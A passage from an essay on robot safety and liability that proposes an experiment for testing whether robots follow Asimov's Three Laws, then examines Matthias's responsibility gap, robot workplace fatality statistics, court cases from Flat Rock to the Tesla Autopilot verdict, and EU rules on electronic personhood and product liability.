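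*ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, makes a related criticism of ASIMOV-Agentic. The benchmark can test how a model behaves, but it does not certify the whole machine or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The proposal promotes its own framework as the remedy, which calls for some caution, but the criticism is sound because a model that passed every test might still have to work with a dirty camera or a faulty brake.

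### A decisive experiment

To find out whether a robot can follow the Three Laws, researchers would have to give the same robot different rules and watch what it does. One version would have the Three Laws, another specific local rules, and a third no rules. All three would use the same current model and receive the same orders, so that no version had an easier test.

The tasks should include harmless orders, orders that would injure someone, and accidents that begin while the robot is doing something else. The researchers could use crash-test dummies for the dangerous parts. They would count needless refusals as well as injuries and failed rescues, because otherwise a robot that refused every order would look safe. They should also reword the orders and have some users try to talk the robot out of its rules.

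The experiment also needs at least one arbitrary rule. A robot that keeps a knife away from a child may be following the First Law, or it may have learned from its training data that people dislike knives near children. But hardly any training data would teach it never to move a blue cup. If the robot leaves blue cups alone when that rule is in its prompt and moves them when it isn't, the written rule is controlling its behaviour.

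A few demonstrations would not be enough. If a robot completes *n* independent trials without a failure, researchers can be about 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate under those conditions is below 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 dangerous trials without an injury.

If the robot with the Three Laws did much better than the one with no rules, and clever users could not persuade it to break them, Wilson's objection would be refuted and Clarke's claim that rules cannot reliably constrain robots would be seriously weakened. If it scored well on written questions but still hurt the dummies, the critics would be right about robots, even though its model interpreted the sentences correctly. The laws made a small difference in the normal ASIMOV test, so the robots with and without them might behave equally well. The laws would then be redundant,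 and the good behaviour would be due to the model's training.

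## Who answers when a robot injures someone?

A robot that got through 3,000 dangerous trials without an injury could still hurt somebody on its first day at work. The Three Laws don't cover what should happen next. They bind the robot, which can't pay a hospital bill or lose a job. Asimov noticed this problem. In his story *Galley Slave* (1957), a professor claims that a proofreading robot has ruined his reputation by altering his book, and sues the robot's manufacturer.

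There is still a serious case for putting duties on the robot. In the half-second before an injury, the robot may be the only one able to prevent it. A court can make a manufacturer pay for a broken arm two years later, but that is too late to prevent the injury. And if the robot learned its behaviour after it left the factory, there may be no person the court can fairly blame.

### The responsibility gap

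Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, named that last argument in *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which means they must know the relevant facts and be free to choose among alternatives.

With an ordinary machine, the operating manual establishes who has control. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and the operator accepts responsibility for it as long as it does that. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault.

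A learning machine upsets this arrangement because no manual can specify what it will do. A neural network stores what it has learned as connection strengths, which nobody can read as they would read code. In reinforcement learning, a machine improves by trial and error while it works, so mistakes are part of the method rather than a sign of bad workmanship. Matthias imagined an improved version of Sony's robot dog Aibo that learns that galloping saves battery power. It then gallops into a small child, although the manufacturer never programmed it to gallop and the parents only switched it on.

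Matthias thought society would not give up such machines, so it would have to face cases in which blaming anyone would be unjust. He did not propose blaming the robot instead. He left it to lawmakers and moral philosophers to work out how to deal with the gap.

The usual reply, in line with Murphy and Woods's operational morality, is that the organisation is responsible because it chose to deploy a robot whose behaviour it could not predict. Even without foreseeing the gallop, Sony could foresee that a moving robot which changes its own gait might run into a child. It could cap the robot's speed, pad its body or keep the learning in the laboratory. Similarly, a zoo that leaves a tiger's cage open is at fault even if it could not predict which visitor the tiger would bite.

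Matthias anticipated part of this reply in his footnotes. He conceded that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without advertising its dangers, but added that there might have been no safer alternative. His best example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it err towards false alarms, because a missed cancer is worse. If the program tells a healthy woman that she has cancer, it's hard to see what the programmer did wrong.

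But Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, and the reply affects them differently. Under strict liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable care, so the law can compensate the woman or the child without finding anyone at fault. There may still be no one to blame, and some victims will mind that very much, but societies already live with accidents that were nobody's fault.

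### How often robots kill people at work

Whether the responsibility gap matters in practice depends partly on what kinds of robots hurt people. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Larry Layne of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) counted 41 deaths, or about 1.6 a year. Layne searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and then read the descriptions.

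He thought he had probably missed some. An earlier NIOSH count, reported in Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*, found 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015, a higher total for a shorter period. "Robot" has no agreed definition, so the two counts may have included different machines. Neither count gives a death rate per robot, so we can't use them to tell whether robots are more dangerous than forklifts or presses.

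Of the 41 deaths Layne studied, 34 involved robots fixed in one place and at least 24 happened during maintenance. Typically a worker went in to clear a jam or clean a sensor while the power was still on. Most of the machines appeared to be traditional industrial robots, for which Layne recommended the old precautions of guarding the area and shutting off and locking the power before anyone enters. In deaths like these, an investigator can usually find a person or company that could have taken those precautions. The responsibility gap argument concerns newer machines, which his data barely cover.

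Injuries are far more common than deaths. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 claims, 85 per cent of which involved no more than a week off work. Claims fell by 51 per cent over the period. The total includes injuries in which no robot struck anyone, as about a fifth of the claims came from overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot parts.

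### Robert Williams and the Ford plant

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, was the first person known to have been killed by a robot in the United States. In January 1979 he climbed into a five-storey automated store to fetch parts. According to testimony reported in The Michigan Daily's *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), the retrieval machine had been giving workers apparently wrong counts of the parts on its shelves. The arm of a one-ton cart hit him in the head. According to Layne, the robot went on working, and half an hour passed before anyone found him.

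His family sued the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, they claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms and made no noise to warn people it was near. A jury awarded them $10 million. The Michigan Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987) gives the grounds as negligence and breach of implied warranty, the unwritten promise that a product is fit for its purpose. Litton then settled for less without admitting fault.

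Litton also tried to recover the money from Ford. It alleged that Ford had promised to train its workers and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout system was on, and had done neither for Williams. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected Litton's claim in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989) because the family had accused Litton itself of negligence and Ford had never expressly agreed to cover such a claim. Without such an agreement, workers' compensation law shields an employer from paying damages for an injured employee.

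The courts therefore never decided whether Ford broke its promises. The verdict shows that a jury could hold a robot's maker responsible under ordinary law in 1983. Litton may not have been the only company at fault, since a rule about insurance determined who could be made to pay.

### A fine in Sweden

When a robot injured a worker in Sweden, his employer paid a fine. In June 2007 the man went to repair a machine for lifting heavy rocks at a factory in Bålsta, north of Stockholm. He thought he had cut the power, but the robot started up and gripped his head, and he broke four ribs before he got free. The Local's *Robot attacked Swedish factory worker* (2009) reports that the fine was 25,000 kronor, then about $3,000, and that the prosecutor criticised the company's safety procedures but also put part of the blame on the worker.

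The prosecutor focused on the procedures, although the headline presented the robot as an attacker. British authorities took the same approach after a robot at a car-parts factory struck Michael Brewer in May 2008 and left him almost paralysed down one side. HRreview's *Firm fined after robot injures worker* reports that his employer was fined £30,000 and ordered to pay £20,000 in costs. The penalty establishes that the employer had the duty, but the sums are small for a manufacturer and probably wouldn't persuade anyone to buy a better fence.

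### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the employee in the driver's seat, was supposed to take over if anything went wrong, but she had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The car was then travelling at roughly 43 miles per hour and was more than 100 metres away, several times the distance it needed to stop. But the software kept changing its classification of her, between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. They had also disabled Volvo's built-in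 emergency braking to prevent the two systems from interfering with each other. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one.

The board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risk and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

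A First Law in the car's software would not have saved Herzberg unless the software had detected that the car was about to hit a person. The engineers could have made the car brake for any large object in its path, and that decision was Uber's.

### Tesla in Florida

On 25 April 2019, George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he bent down to look for the phone and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

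Tesla blamed the driver, as it had in earlier cases. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this defense had succeeded in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking. But Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to rely on Autopilot. The judge let their main claims go to a jury, which found against Tesla in August 2025, deciding that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had not adequately warned drivers.

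The jurors put 33 per cent of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on McGee, who had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Michigan Public (2025) reports compensatory damages of $129 million, with Tesla's share about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026).

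Tesla says that a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its compensatory damages. Tesla applies the multiple to its $43 million share, so it would owe about $172 million in total, including compensatory damages. The plaintiffs apply it to the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which gives a limit of $387 million and would not reduce the punitive award.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), and Tesla appealed. Others backed the appeal in July. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the court to reverse the judgment or cut the punitive award, as Electrek reports in *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit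 to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The second point is weaker than it sounds, since a company can deserve punishment for its own share of the fault, which in this case was a third.

The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla was still asking the appeal court to vacate the verdict when Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) appeared on 9 November. Until the court rules, the case is an uncertain guide to what American manufacturers owe.

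### Does the nearest person take the blame?

Tesla's argument resembles a pattern that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in a 2019 article, where she introduced the term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her main examples were the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

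| Accident | Person nearest the controls | What happened to that person | What happened to the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat Rock, 1979 | None; the store was automatic | – | Litton lost at trial and settled; Ford paid Litton nothing |
| Bålsta, 2007 | The injured worker | The prosecutor blamed him in part | His employer paid a fine |
| Tempe, 2018 | Vasquez | Criminal conviction and probation | Uber settled and faced no charges |
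| Key Largo, 2019 | McGee | The jury put 67 per cent on him; he settled | Tesla owes $243 million, subject to appeal |

Tempe fits Elish's claim best. Vasquez was the only person convicted, although other people had disabled the brakes, removed her colleague and written software that did not expect a pedestrian there. Uber had also given her a job that people do badly, watching for hours over a machine that rarely needs help. But the safety board thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so it was reasonable to blame her, though not to hold her alone criminally responsible.

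The other accidents fit less well. At Flat Rock the jury held a distant manufacturer responsible, and in Sweden the company paid even though the prosecutor criticised the injured man. In Florida the driver bore most of the responsibility, but the company owes more money.

These four cases suggest that Elish's claim holds better for punishment than for compensation, though they were chosen because they are well known and can't show how often she is right. A victim's lawyer looks for a defendant with money, which means the company. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular person committed a crime, and it is much easier to prove that one woman was watching television than that hundreds of engineers and managers shared a fault. Elish's claim also describes well what companies argue, whether or not the court agrees.

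### Electronic persons

Legislators might be tempted to hold the robot responsible when responsibility is hard to divide among people. The European Parliament considered this in a resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics, which it passed by 396 votes to 123. The resolution begins with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robots. It then states that Asimov's laws must be regarded as directed at "the designers, producers and operators of robots", because nobody can convert the laws into machine code.

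This reading is surprising because all three laws begin with "A robot". It turns Asimov's machine ethics into roboethics, as the British drafters had done when they wrote that humans are the responsible agents, but it keeps his name. The members did not explain how the Second Law, which requires a robot to obey human orders, would apply to a designer, who presumably does not have to obey everyone.

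The same resolution asked the European Commission to consider several ways of compensating victims, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register of robots. The last option was a special legal status "in the long run", under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution did not bind the Commission, and it stated that for the time being responsibility must lie with a human.

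The proposal was more reasonable than the headlines about robot rights. A company is a legal person without being conscious. If a robot had its own fund, a man with a broken leg could claim from it without first finding out whether the programmer, the seller or the owner was to blame, which would bypass Matthias's responsibility gap.

The weakness of making a robot an "electronic person", liable for the injuries it causes, is that people have to supply its money. Suppose an owner gives a robot a fund of €50,000 and it causes injuries worth €2 million. If the robot alone is liable, the victim loses €1.95 million and the owner owes nothing more. Joanna Bryson, who had helped write the British principles, warned with the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant in 2017 that people could use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability in this way. Compulsory insurance would also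 pay the victim quickly, without making the robot a legal person.

In April 2018 more than 150 European experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics wrote an open letter to the Commission opposing the idea. They thought it overestimated what robots could do and owed too much to science fiction. They also went through the legal models on which a robot's status might be based:

- If the model were a natural person, the robot would acquire human rights, such as a right to dignity.
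- If it were a company, there would have to be human beings behind the robot to represent and direct it.
- If it were a trust, a human trustee would still have to manage it.

The objection to the company model is the strongest, because electronic personality would not remove the need to find a responsible human. The Commission never proposed this status, and in October 2020 the Parliament dropped the idea and asked instead for rules based on the liability of people who operate AI systems.

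### European law in December 2026

The European Union has instead made it easier to sue manufacturers. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after that date. The 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. The new directive counts software, including AI, as a product, so the company that wrote a robot's control program can be liable as well as the company that built its body.

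Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not negligence. This could still be difficult if only the manufacturer understands how the robot works. A court can therefore order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It may also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

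The directive deals with Matthias's problem almost directly. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. According to the introductory text, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The owners of the galloping dog would therefore have a good claim for their child's injuries. Matthias also imagined an executive who loses a business deal because a learning lift keeps him waiting. He would have no claim under the directive, because it does not cover purely financial losses.

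It also lets manufacturers escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that looks very like the responsibility gap. Member states may exclude this defence.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people sue those at fault for their injuries, such as a hospital that used a robot carelessly. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that the fault caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Claims against the users of robots therefore depend mainly on each country's own law.

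The Machinery Regulation aims to prevent injuries. It applies from 20 January 2027, and the older Machinery Directive remains in force until then. Under the new regulation, an independent body must assess safety components whose behaviour changes through machine learning. Manufacturers must design self-evolving machines to stay within their defined task and space, record data on safety decisions, and allow correction at any time.

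The limit on task and space is a rule for a robot's behaviour, but the law places it on the manufacturer.

### When duties on people would fall short

In each of the four accidents, a court or investigator thought that someone could have taken a known precaution and did not. So these cases don't show whether placing duties on people is enough. A better test would be an injury where investigators found that everyone had fulfilled their duties.

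Suppose a robot helps nursing home residents walk. The manufacturer tested it by the best methods available, and the home trained its staff and installed every update. After a year of learning, the robot develops a way of steadying people that no expert had thought possible, and it breaks a woman's hip before the nurse beside her can react. If the manufacturer proved that nobody could have discovered the defect, the woman might receive no compensation in a country that allows this defence, and her court case would be an example of Matthias's gap.

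Legislators could close this gap in liability by abolishing the defence or setting up a fund, so that people would again pay for the injury. Repeated injuries would be harder to deal with. Suppose several manufacturers met every duty and compensated every victim, but their robots kept breaking hips, while a robot with some general rule against harm did not. This would be strong evidence that careful people are not enough and that the robot needs something like the First Law. Even then, the sensible response would be to require manufacturers to install the rule.

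The robot itself could be made answerable only if it owned something a court could take away or cared about being punished, and if the prospect of that loss or punishment changed how it behaved. A company that could meet all its duties by blaming such a robot would have very little reason to build the next one better.
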